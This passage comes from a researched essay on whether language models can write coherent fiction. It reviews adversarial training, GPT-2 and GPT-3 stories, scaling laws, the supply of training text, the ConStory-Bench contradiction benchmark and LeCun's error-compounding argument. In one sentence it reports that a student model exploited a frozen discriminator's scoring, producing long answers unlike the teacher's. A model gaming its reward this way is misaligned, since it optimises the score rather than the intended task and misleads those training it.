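Researchers got fluent text by other means, first by training larger networks, such as GPT-2, on ordinary next-token prediction, and then by post-training on human preferences. This post-training kept SeqGAN's basic arrangement but replaced the discriminator with a reward model trained on people's rankings. Developers usually freeze the reward model before they train the generator against it. Work on fiction has developed the reward model further. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), for example, trains one that explains in words why one story is better than another.

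A frozen scorer is easier to exploit, which is why Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, brought back the discriminator. They wanted small open models to learn from GPT-5-Chat, a commercial model whose answers they could read but whose internal probabilities they could not. The discriminator starts as a copy of the small model and learns to give GPT-5-Chat's answer a higher score than the small model's answer to the same prompt. Its training penalty is:

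−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

σ squeezes the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. The student, meanwhile, trains to raise its own score.

With a frozen discriminator, the student began exploiting the scoring after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were nothing like GPT-5-Chat's. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. GPT-4o's scores for a 14-billion-parameter student rose from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 after ordinary training on the same answers and 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat itself. These differences are small and come from an automatic judge, though human raters also preferred the adversarially trained students in most comparisons. Results still depend on the balance between the two networks. When Chi and colleagues skipped the discriminator's preliminary training, a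 7-billion-parameter student did slightly worse than with ordinary training. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds on this work by keeping comparisons over time to steady the discriminator.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a discriminator for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. A single model plays both parts. As the writer, it reasons and produces an answer. As the critic, it compares that answer with an expert's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The comparison addresses a problem that follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' theory, in which a perfect generator reduces the discriminator to random guesses that teach the generator nothing. Cai and colleagues found that training became unstable when the critic judged single answers, and that direct comparison with the option of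 a tie gave steadier rewards. They also kept old answers in the critic's training so that it would not forget earlier mistakes.

On an arithmetic puzzle that asks for four numbers to be combined to make 24, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 54.4% of cases. Training on the expert answers alone gave 40.7%, and reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers gave 57.7%. The poetry results are closer to fiction. GPT-5 compared each poem with an expert's, and an equal match would give a win rate of 50%:

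| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Ordinary training on expert poems | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.0% | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 0.0% | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% |

The largest model still lost three times out of four, but all the models in the last column used the same method, so the rise there does reflect size. Cai and colleagues also report that the model learned to break a request into themes and stylistic constraints before writing. This is a modest kind of planning, and the model learned it from training that rewarded only the finished poem.

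In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 human stories written in response to Reddit prompts. A language model acting as judge compared the model's story with the human one. If the model's story was better, the reward was the discriminator's probability that a person had written it. Otherwise, the reward was 0. The model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, according to a stronger judge not used in training.

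Training on the judge's verdict alone gave a marginally higher win rate but made the stories more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, against 10% of the human stories. The discriminator counteracts this by lowering the reward for features that the machine overuses. In Goodfellow and colleagues' theory, the ideal discriminator calculates the probability that a person wrote a text as h/(h + m), where h is how often people produce such a text and m is how often the machine does. If it used only tone, it would give an ominous story 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. An equally good story without the ominous tone would earn nearly four times the reward. Adversarial training therefore preserved variety that would have been lost by training on the verdict alone, although in 2018 it had reduced variety compared with ordinary prediction.

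Without the judge, the discriminator improved the win rate only slightly. It also did badly when given the full stories, because it relied heavily on their length, and the model's stories swung between long and short during training. Damani and colleagues therefore gave it summaries of each story's plot, style and tone instead. They acknowledge that careful engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

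### Whether the limits came from the method, the size or the data

The early systems lost variety mainly because of the adversarial method as researchers then practised it. The best evidence is Caccia and colleagues' comparison, in which the same code gave better results with adversarial training switched off. ScratchGAN shows that careful training could prevent outright collapse, but it made the text considerably less fluent.

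Size accounts for much of the rest. The ordinary models in these comparisons were also small LSTMs, and their sentences often made little sense either. Later adversarial systems do far better, and Cai and colleagues' poetry results improve with size alone. But the systems of 2018 and 2026 also differ in how they were trained. The recent ones all start from models that learned to write by next-token prediction on enormous corpora, so the discriminator only has to adjust a model that already writes competently. ScratchGAN's generator had no such pretraining.

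The adversarial and ordinary models learned from the same text, so the data cannot explain the difference between them, and the failures of text GANs do not show a limit to learning from data. Those failures also do not count against the novels in the wider dispute, because the network behind *1 the Road* learned by ordinary prediction, as the leading text models do in their pre-training. The claim that "adversarially trained" text models hit a wall is true of a group of small sentence generators from the late 2010s, but it does not cover larger models trained by prediction.

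No one has tested whether a discriminator could teach a model to plot a novel. Chi and colleagues capped answers at 1,536 tokens, about 1% of a novel, and the stories in Damani and colleagues' experiment were the kind people post on Reddit. Their summaries suggest a way to try it. A discriminator given an accurate summary of a whole book could learn to tell whether the events follow from one another as they do in human novels, though it would catch the misplaced key only if the summary mentioned it.

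## Fiction by GPT-2 and GPT-3, and what larger models repaired

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) were transformers, a different kind of network from the one behind *1 the Road*, and they learned by next-token prediction from far more text. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Both models are long obsolete, so their stories are of historical interest and are not evidence of what a model of 2026 can write. OpenAI had not yet added the post-training that complicates later comparisons, so most of the difference between the two comes from scale.

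### How a transformer reaches back

An LSTM must compress everything it uses from the earlier text into one running state. A transformer keeps separate lists of numbers for every token in its context window, and a calculation called attention lets each new token draw on any of them directly.

In each layer, the network computes three lists from every token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what information would help at this point in the text, the key describes what kind of information a token carries, and the value is the information itself. For the newest token, the calculation has three steps:

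1. Multiply its query q by the key k of each token so far, entry by entry, and add up the products. This gives every token a score.
2. Divide the scores by √d, where d is the length of the lists, and convert them into weights that add up to 1.
3. Average the values of all the tokens, using those weights.

In symbols, with both sums running over all the tokens so far:

weight of token j = e^(q·k(j)/√d) / Σ e^(q·k(i)/√d)

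output = Σ weight(j) × value(j)

Suppose a storm breaks early in a scene and the text now reads "the deck was". If the scores after the division are 4 for "storm", 1 for "carpenter" and 0 for "breakfast", the weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so nearly all the information this calculation adds comes from "storm". A transformer runs several such calculations in parallel in every layer, and even the smallest GPT-2 had 12 layers.

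A transformer can use the storm about as easily from 900 tokens back as from 10, because attention covers either distance in one step. An LSTM's forget gate would have to preserve that information through every step in between. Attention also helps in training, because if the model wrongly predicts "dry", the correction passes directly back to the parameters that encoded "storm". In an LSTM, truncated training may never carry the correction back that far. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text with the same context window. The LSTMs matched the transformers on tokens near the start of the window but did worse on later ones.

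The disadvantage is that every token must be compared with every token before it, so doubling the window roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Early windows were therefore short, at 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3. The web text that Kaplan and colleagues used had about 1.4 tokens per word. At that rate, GPT-2's window held about 720 words, or two and a half pages of a paperback, and GPT-3's held about 1,450 words, or five pages. A 100,000-word novel would fill GPT-2's window about 140 times and GPT-3's about 70 times.

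Once a story is longer than the context window, the program has to drop the oldest text. An LSTM could in principle still retain some information from chapter 1 while generating chapter 20, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not.

### What GPT-2 improved in 150-word stories

*Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu and colleagues, 2019) compared the smallest version of GPT-2, a general-purpose model, with the Fusion Model, which other researchers had designed for stories. GPT-2 had fewer parameters, 117 million against 255 million, but had learned from 45 times as much text. The Fusion Model had trained only on stories that people wrote on Reddit in response to prompts. See and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on the same stories, then had both models write 150-word stories for 1,000 prompts.

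They also tested how well each model predicted and ranked stories by people:

| Test on human stories | Random guessing | Fusion Model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per word (lower is better) | – | 37.5 | 31.5 |
| Matches a story to its own prompt out of ten | 10% | 39.8% | 80.2% |
| Prefers a version with two neighbouring sentences swapped (lower is better) | 93.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% |

The result for prompts is the most striking because the Fusion Model's designers had built it to keep stories relevant to their prompts. More training text may not be the whole explanation. See and colleagues suspected that the transformer's attention also contributed, and their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the extra text.

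GPT-2 did no better than the Fusion Model on repetition, which depended almost entirely on how the program picked tokens. See and colleagues used top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable tokens at each step and draws one of them. At k = 10, 42% of the words in the Fusion Model's stories were distinct, against 60% in human stories, and GPT-2 was nearly as repetitive. At k = 2, GPT-2 wrote "I've always been a strong man" twice in a row. With k close to the size of the whole vocabulary, both models matched the human rate, which showed that they had learned how often people repeat themselves and that the sampling method had hidden it.

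But the more varied stories made little sense. One prompt asked for a world without sleep in which the hero becomes the first person to dream. In GPT-2's story, at k = 1,000, the narrator is in bed in the opening sentence, and soon he has "hired the services of a dog" and is trying to drive a car through the lawn. See and colleagues concluded that progress would require better reasoning, knowledge and planning, which is close to premise 3 of the argument from machine-written novels. The story is weak support for that premise, because at k = 1,000 the program sometimes draws a very improbable word and the model then has to continue from it, much as Goodwin's network had to finish "military app". See and colleagues also used only the smallest version of GPT-2 and no human judges.

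The test with swapped sentences is harder to interpret. GPT-2 nearly always gave the correct order a higher probability, yet its own sentences followed one another without much logic. It may have relied on local clues, such as a "he" that comes before the name it refers to, which can reveal a swap without any information about where the story is going.

### A pirate story by GPT-3

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave GPT-3 three human-written stories as examples, followed by the words "Once upon a time". In one resulting story, a pirate prefers chasing sharks away from his ship to sailing abroad for booty. He is "a good pirate, a noble pirate, an honest pirate" who would rather be at home with his wife and son than out at sea.

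This is far better than GPT-2's passage about the dog. The sentences are all about the same man, the phrase "an honest pirate" works as a joke, and a sailor who longs for his family is a good start for a plot. But nothing has happened yet. Three sentences in a row begin with "He was", and two of them are about what he "would rather" do. His preferences also seem to conflict, since a man who wants to be at home has no obvious reason to enjoy chasing sharks. A reader can reconcile them, and a novelist might develop the conflict, but the published excerpt ends before it is clear whether GPT-3 did.

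Clark and colleagues asked untrained readers whether story passages of about 100 words came from a person or a machine. Readers were right 62% of the time with the largest GPT-2 and 48% of the time with GPT-3, which is no better than guessing. However, the human stories were unedited Reddit posts, and when readers explained their answers, they commented on spelling, grammar and style nearly twice as often as on content. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3 had become fluent, but the passages were too short to have a plot and had little room for contradictions.

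Other studies from the period had similar limits, and none tested narrative structure. *The Next Chapter* (2023) reports that crowd workers rated GPT-3's stories above those of earlier systems and as good as or better than human ones, but for one collection it used only the first ten sentences of each human story. Some of GPT-3's news-like stories also took details from real reports. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), the GPT-3 models could write up to 1,600 tokens but usually stopped far earlier, and the researchers shortened the human stories to match.

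### Which errors shrank with size

The most detailed comparison of the two models used news instead of fiction. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, paid trained crowd workers to mark every error in 1,300 paragraphs by people and by models of several sizes. The workers labelled each error by type, which shows what scale repaired and what it did not:

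- Violations of common sense, factual errors and general incoherence became less frequent from GPT-2 to GPT-3, though human text still had the fewest.
- Errors in arithmetic and grammar, and departures from the prompt, stopped improving before GPT-3.
- Contradictions and redundancy became more frequent in some of the medium or large models than in the smallest.

Dou and colleagues have a good explanation for why contradictions increased with model size. The smallest GPT-2's text was so often incoherent that it rarely contained anything definite enough to contradict. The same is true of *1 the Road*. The number of contradictions can therefore rise as a model improves, so counting them is informative only for models whose text already makes sense from one sentence to the next.

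Sampling also mattered here. When the program always chose GPT-3's most probable token, the text had more errors than that of the largest GPT-2, which is over a hundred times smaller. When Dou and colleagues added a penalty that lowers a token's score in proportion to how often it has already appeared, GPT-3's paragraphs had about as few marked errors as human ones. Small changes in the wording of the prompt could also radically change the quality, according to a blog post titled *GPT-3*, in which an early user had the model write story openings from four slightly different prompts, five times each.

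So some of what critics took for missing understanding was the result of poorly chosen settings. The comparison also seems to weaken premise 4, that larger models of the same kind will not supply understanding or planning, because common sense improved with scale and is part of understanding on most accounts. The comparison did not test planning, because Dou and colleagues' paragraphs had at most 145 tokens.

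### What ten times the computation buys

Kaplan and colleagues published their results a few months before GPT-3 appeared. They trained transformers of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted formulas to the loss L, the average penalty −ln p per token:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the amount of computation. One unit of C is a thousand trillion operations per second sustained for a day. Each formula applies when the other two quantities are not limiting the model's performance.

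Ten times the computation reduces the loss by 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the computation. These returns were small but predictable. GPT-3's training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.76. The curve that OpenAI later fitted to the GPT-3 models gives 1.73.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most of any extra computation to make the model larger. With ten times as much computation, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this advice after training more than 400 models. Under their square-root rule, the same tenfold increase calls for about 3.2 times the size and 3.2 times the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview,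 attributes the earlier mistake to extrapolating from unfinished training runs, which made large models trained on little text look better than they were.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters but only about a quarter of the training text. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. The resulting rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, GPT-3 should have trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, but it trained on about 300 billion.

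Their formula for the loss also has a floor, E, which Kaplan and colleagues' formulas lack:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

The floor is the uncertainty that no model could remove, since even the best-informed reader can't always guess an author's next word. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, which gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla. Ten times the computation, divided equally between model size and training data, would lower that to 1.86. This would cut the total loss by only 4%, but the part above the floor by 29%. Whether that gain is large or small depends on what makes up the loss above the floor.

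### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave an optimistic answer in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that works at any size, such as attention, training larger networks on more data will produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour, without anyone having to invent a separate mechanism for logic or planning.

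Branwen follows a model through its training, measuring its error in bits per character. The largest reductions in error come early, as the model learns letter frequencies and spelling, which is what Shannon's figures would suggest. At around 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense, and between 1 and 2 a short passage can pass for human. People predict text with an error of about 0.7 bits per character.

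Branwen asks what is left for a model to learn after it has learned the local patterns. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", guessing between "he" and "she" at random adds one bit to the model's loss, which is less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence. Branwen estimates that calling a character alive and then, ten sentences later, dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Such errors barely change the average, but they are what remains when spelling and grammar are perfect. Branwen writes that "the last bits are deepest" because the model can then reduce its loss further only by keeping track of who is alive, what ice does in a freezer and what a dozen scheming dinner guests believe about one another.

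He also explains why a model would not lower its loss by memorisation alone. A table of sums is easy to learn and works well at first, but a large corpus contains far more sums than a model could store, and eventually the most compact way to predict them all is to do arithmetic. The same reasoning would apply to plots. No model can store every possible betrayal, so learning what betrayals have in common may take less capacity.

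Much of the evidence for this argument came from GPT-3. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training, and GPT-2 was much worse at this. Branwen writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the comparison seems to mix units. The 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 is in natural-logarithm units, in which GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the reduction was closer to a quarter. If anything, this strengthens his case, since a smaller improvement in prediction brought the same new abilities.

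### From lower loss to understanding

The argument is hard to resist in the limiting case. A program that predicted every text as well as a person could, including the next line of any conversation or the last page of any detective story, would do everything that we normally take as evidence of understanding. Some philosophers would still deny that it understood anything, but premise 4 would have lost its practical force. The argument is harder to apply to any particular model, because a model can have a lower prediction error than earlier ones and still be far from the lowest possible error.

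The essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that the abilities that matter might all lie in the last small part of the loss above the floor. Differences there would be too small to measure, and no affordable increase in scale would reach those abilities. Branwen had raised a similar doubt, that a model might keep learning surface facts without ever learning anything deeper.

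An 11% reduction in loss saves about 66,000 of the 600,000 bits needed to encode a novel, whereas remembering a thousand facts like the key in the clock, at 5 bits each, would save only 5,000. A model could therefore achieve the whole 11% through better vocabulary and more knowledge of the world, and still forget every such fact. We can't tell from the loss alone which kind of improvement took place.

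Some evidence suggests that the deeper kind did occur. Kaplan and colleagues found that prediction improves as more context becomes available, and that it improves faster in larger models. Size therefore improved models' use of earlier text as well as their knowledge. The gains also carried over almost fully to kinds of text that the models had not trained on, including books, so they did not come only from familiarity with one corpus. Dou and colleagues' results on common sense also support this. I would not expect all these results from a model that had only memorised more phrases, though none of them involves more than a few pages of text.

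That last limitation is built into the measurements. Kaplan and colleagues averaged their loss over windows of 1,024 tokens. No such window contains both the scene in chapter 1 where the key is hidden and the scene in chapter 20 where it is found, so learning how they are connected does not lower the loss. The fitted curves describe prediction over about 720 words. Extending them to novels assumes that scale improves prediction in the same way when it depends on connections across 100,000 words, and nobody could test this until windows became longer.

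Accurate forecasts of a model's loss do not make its abilities predictable. Branwen asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's new abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of". Optimists can take this as a reason to expect more surprises, but it also means that no one could use the loss curve to predict how much computation a coherent novel would need.

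### The supply of human text

Branwen also worried that a model "might require more text than exists". Hoffmann and colleagues made this worry more pressing. Under their rule, a hundred times the computation needs ten times the text, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had called for three to four times the text.

The best-known estimate comes from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), they put the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at the same pace, developers would run out between 2026 and 2032. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scaling, told a conference that pre-training as people knew it would end. He said there was only one internet and compared its text to a fossil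 fuel.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how far training on the rest of the stock of human text could reduce the loss. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take about 740 times as much computation to train as Llama 3.1 405B. The loss above the floor would fall by more than half, from about 0.13 for Llama to 0.05. These figures are uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained. By Branwen's argument, the loss that remained would be the most valuable part.

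Developers have also begun to train models on more text per parameter. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterwards. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter, nearly twice that ratio.

There are three main responses to the shortage, each of which Sutskever mentioned or developers were already pursuing. One is to train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. In mathematics, a developer can generate a million solutions and discard the wrong ones, so the new text is better than the model's average output. For fiction, a developer would need a way to pick out the stories with good plots, or the model would learn from its own muddled endings.

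Reinforcement learning needs little new human text, because its experience is limited mainly by the supply of problems and computation, but it has the same difficulty with scoring a novel. The remaining option is to use more computation on each answer. A model can write out its reasoning, compare several attempts or revise a draft before giving a final answer. This needs no additional human text at the time of writing, and it suits fiction better than the other two options, since novelists also outline and revise.

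By October 2026, the period in which Villalobos and colleagues expected human text to run out had begun. Developers publish too little about their corpora for outsiders to know how much text they have left. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has become a standard part of training, and the large gains in mathematics and software since GPT-3 show that progress there no longer depends on human text alone. A shortage of text would make Premise 4 true in its narrow sense, because larger models of the same kind would have no more data to learn from. But the cause would be how much people have written, so it would not show that prediction cannot produce understanding.

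## Counting contradictions in 10,000-word stories: ConStory-Bench (2026)

Tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on fiction mostly used passages of 100 or 150 words. By 2025, some models could write 9,000 words in response to a single request. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts the contradictions in these models' stories. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, mainly measures consistency, though a few of its error types, such as abandoned mysteries, concern narrative structure.

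### How the checker finds a contradiction

Li and colleagues collected stories from seven public datasets and had o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, turn each one into a request for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The 2,000 requests are of four kinds:

- Generation (751 requests) gives the model only a minimal set-up. One request is for a story about a dog that has lived on table scraps and must now keep to a strict diet.
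- Continuation (432) supplies an opening, which the model has to carry through to an end.
- Expansion (422) supplies an outline to fill in, such as a pizza shop manager's run-in with three moose on a late delivery in Alaska.
- Completion (395) fixes the beginning and the ending and leaves the model to connect them.

The same o4-mini then checks each finished story:

1. It searches the story for one category of error at a time, using a prompt that lists what to look for, and extracts passages that might conflict.
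2. It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it quotes both passages, gives their positions and explains why they conflict.
4. It puts the results into a standard report, so that a person can look up the quotations.

In one story, Dorian has blue eyes in paragraph 6, while in paragraph 17 he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes". The checker files this under appearance mismatches, one of 19 subtypes in five categories:

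| Category | Subtypes | An example of what counts |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot logic | 6 | The same journey takes two different lengths of time |
| Characterisation | 4 | A character forgets someone she knows well |
| World-building and setting | 3 | Magic breaks its own stated rules |
| Facts and details | 3 | A name, a number or an eye colour changes |
| Narrative and style | 3 | The narration slips from "I" to "he" |

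The main score is the consistency error density (CED), the number of errors per 10,000 words. For a story with E errors and W words:

CED = E / (W / 10,000)

Two errors in 8,000 words give a CED of 2.5. A model's score is its average CED over all its stories, and lower is better.

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, point out that the released code counts errors by how many of the 19 subtypes occur in a story, so Dorian's eyes could change colour four times and add only one error. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) also uses the subtype count. When Wan and Chen counted every contradiction in stories of about 10,000 words, the error density for plainly prompted models rose by about half.

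### How far to trust the checker

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had another model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were deliberate ones. Two professional web novelists found only 14% or 17%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. But they earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, so their results are a poor guide to what a careful reader could find.

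Even some of the published examples are unconvincing. In one, the narrator lives beneath the ruins of an opera house, and the supposed contradiction is a later passage that begins "It happened on a night when the opera house was alive". That sounds like a memory from before the building fell into ruin. In another, a hitchhiker has been travelling since he was 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later puts his time on the road at about six years. The checker treated the first statement as meaning ten years of travel, but if he set out in 1990 and the story takes place in 1996, both statements are true.

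Other evidence suggests that models are unreliable at this kind of reading. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) planted plot holes in old short stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends. Their program picked a fact from the first act, had a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false, and joined the original first act to the rest of the rewritten version. A miller with one daughter in the first act, for instance, might have two at her wedding, with no explanation for the second. Human readers then confirmed that the contradictions were real.

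The models had to decide whether each story contained a plot hole. Half of them did, so guessing would give 50%:

| Reader | Short stories (731 words on average) | Longer stories (2,703 words on average) |
|---|---|---|
| English undergraduates | 76% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 56% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning effort | 62% | 56% |

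The best model matched the students on the short stories, but no model did much better than chance on the longer ones. More reasoning rarely helped, and o1 was slightly less accurate at high effort than at low. The models mistook a character's bluff for a continuity error or miscounted the characters still alive, whereas the students mostly overlooked details.

This is better evidence than anything in the early novels for premise 3, that incoherence comes from a lack of understanding. The models were only reading, so an unlucky token could not have spoiled the plot, and stories of 2,700 words fitted easily into their context windows. However, all of these models are now obsolete. The results also bear on ConStory-Bench's checker, o4-mini, which is the successor to o3-mini. ConStory-Bench helps it more by using a separate prompt for each category, but the stories are three times as long. The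 benchmark's scores are best treated as rough rankings of models, and small differences between them should be ignored.

### Scores for the models of 2025

Li and colleagues tested models available in 2025. This selection includes the best and worst of the general-purpose ones:

| Model | CED | Average words per story | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
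| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

The checker reported about one error for every 11 of GPT-5's stories. Even if it missed half the errors, most of these stories would contain no contradiction. Premise 2 therefore looks out of date for the best models, at least for consistency in stories of this length. The result is much weaker evidence about narrative structure.

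Length makes the other scores harder to compare. GPT-4o had as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were a seventh as long. *ConWriter* (2026) warns that a model that writes much less than requested can look more consistent than it is. Averaging over stories also distorts the scores, because one error in a 500-word story gives it a CED of 20. Dividing each model's total errors by its total words lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's score to about 0.41 and barely changes GPT-5's. Li and colleagues also ranked the models on each prompt by W / (1 + E), which rewards long stories with few errors. GPT-5 stays first in that ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises to second and Gemini 2.5 Pro falls to sixth.

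More than half of the errors by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 concerned facts and details, and errors in timeline and plot logic were the next most common. Most models did worst when they had to invent a story from a minimal set-up. GPT-5 instead had its highest error density (0.188) in stories whose ending was fixed in advance.

Li and colleagues scored only machine-written stories, so there is no human CED for comparison. Ahuja and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They had models retell fairy tales in a modern setting, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for plot holes, with a second pass to verify its findings. It flagged plot holes in 14% of the human originals, 27% of the retellings by the most consistent model and 53% of those by the least consistent. The models also summarized another set of stories, and Claude flagged 31% of the originals and at least 45% of the models' summaries.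 In one summary, a dragon begins a year-long sleep and then chases the prince, because the model left out the brothers who woke the dragon.

The comparison favours the human writers in two ways. Ahuja and colleagues chose the detector for its accuracy on a set of stories that included the first group of originals, for which the correct answer was always "no plot hole". A retelling also has to move old events into a new setting, so a talking horse that is normal in a fairy tale becomes a plot hole in a modern town. The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but it applies to models from 2024 and early 2025.

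### Newer scores, and the effect of scaffolds

Li and colleagues last updated their public leaderboard in March 2026. The closest thing to a later version is *MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models on 38 of the prompts. With no scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.520, Claude Opus 4.7 0.199, GPT-5.4 0.193 and GPT-5.5 0.067. If the stories averaged 9,000 words, GPT-5.5 made two or three errors in the whole sample and GPT-5.4 made six or seven, so the difference could easily be chance. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of o4-mini, so these scores should not be ranked with the original ones. In Wan and Chen's set-up, GPT-5.6 Luna, another 2026 model, scored 5.4.

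Ma and colleagues also tested four existing story-writing scaffolds and their own, MUSE. With every model, all five produced more contradictions than the plain prompt. The worst result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13.4, compared with 0.520 without a scaffold. This is probably because a model writing 9,000 words in one go has the whole story in its context window, whereas a scaffold that uses separate calls has to pass every important detail between them.

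The choice of memory system makes a large difference. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, GPT-5 wrote stories in segments with different memory systems, and its CED was 0.185 with the best of them but above 1 with another. At this length, then, the best models do not need scaffolds to keep their error rates low. This supports the reply that better models overcome the problem by themselves, though "better" here includes post-training as well as size.

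### Where the contradictions fall

For most of the error subtypes that Li and colleagues analysed by position, the original fact appeared a fifth to a quarter of the way through the story, and the contradiction appeared between a third and a half of the way through. The average gap between the two was 23% to 31% of the story's length, or roughly 2,000 to 2,800 words in a GPT-5 story. Slips in narrative perspective were the exception, with an average gap of under 5%.

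Those distances would have exceeded GPT-3's context window, but they fit easily within the windows of 2025 models. The model still had the sentence about Dorian's blue eyes in its context when it made them emerald, so the error came from failing to use that sentence, not from a short window.

Li and colleagues also measured how uncertain two small Qwen models were at each token, using the entropy of their predictions. It averaged 1.28 bits in passages with errors, compared with 1.14 bits over the whole text for one model and 1.07 for the other. The researchers suggest that a program could check the story whenever uncertainty is high. That may be useful, but the link is weaker evidence about causes than it seems, because factual errors occur in names, colours and numbers, which are hard to predict even in a consistent story. A fairer test would compare the models' uncertainty on wrong eye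 colours with their uncertainty on correct ones.

### LeCun's argument that errors compound

The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. This bears on a well-known argument by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces it to a paper of 2022, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun was still making the case in September 2025. ("Auto-regressive" means that the model generates each token from the ones before it.)

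Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, whatever happened at the other tokens. Then the probability that a text of n tokens stays acceptable is:

P = (1 − e)^n

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives the example of e at 1%, which leaves a 37% probability of no error after 100 tokens. Miranda notes that this probability halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1% and every 700 when e is 0.1%. At 1.4 tokens per word, one of GPT-5's stories in ConStory-Bench has about 12,700 tokens. With e at 0.1%, about three in a million stories of that length would reach the end without an error. LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller but denies that it can remove the problem.

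If we count only contradictions as errors, GPT-5's CED of 0.113 means one error in about 124,000 tokens. The probability of a flawless text then halves every 61,000 words. So the formula may be right but matter little for a short story, because e can be very small.

Li and colleagues found no sign of "compounding" in the sense that one error leads to others. If it did, the number of errors should grow faster than length, and contradictions should cluster towards the end of a story. The number of errors did not grow faster than length, and the average contradiction came before the midpoint for all seven subtypes they tabulated, though the checker may notice early contradictions more readily than late ones.

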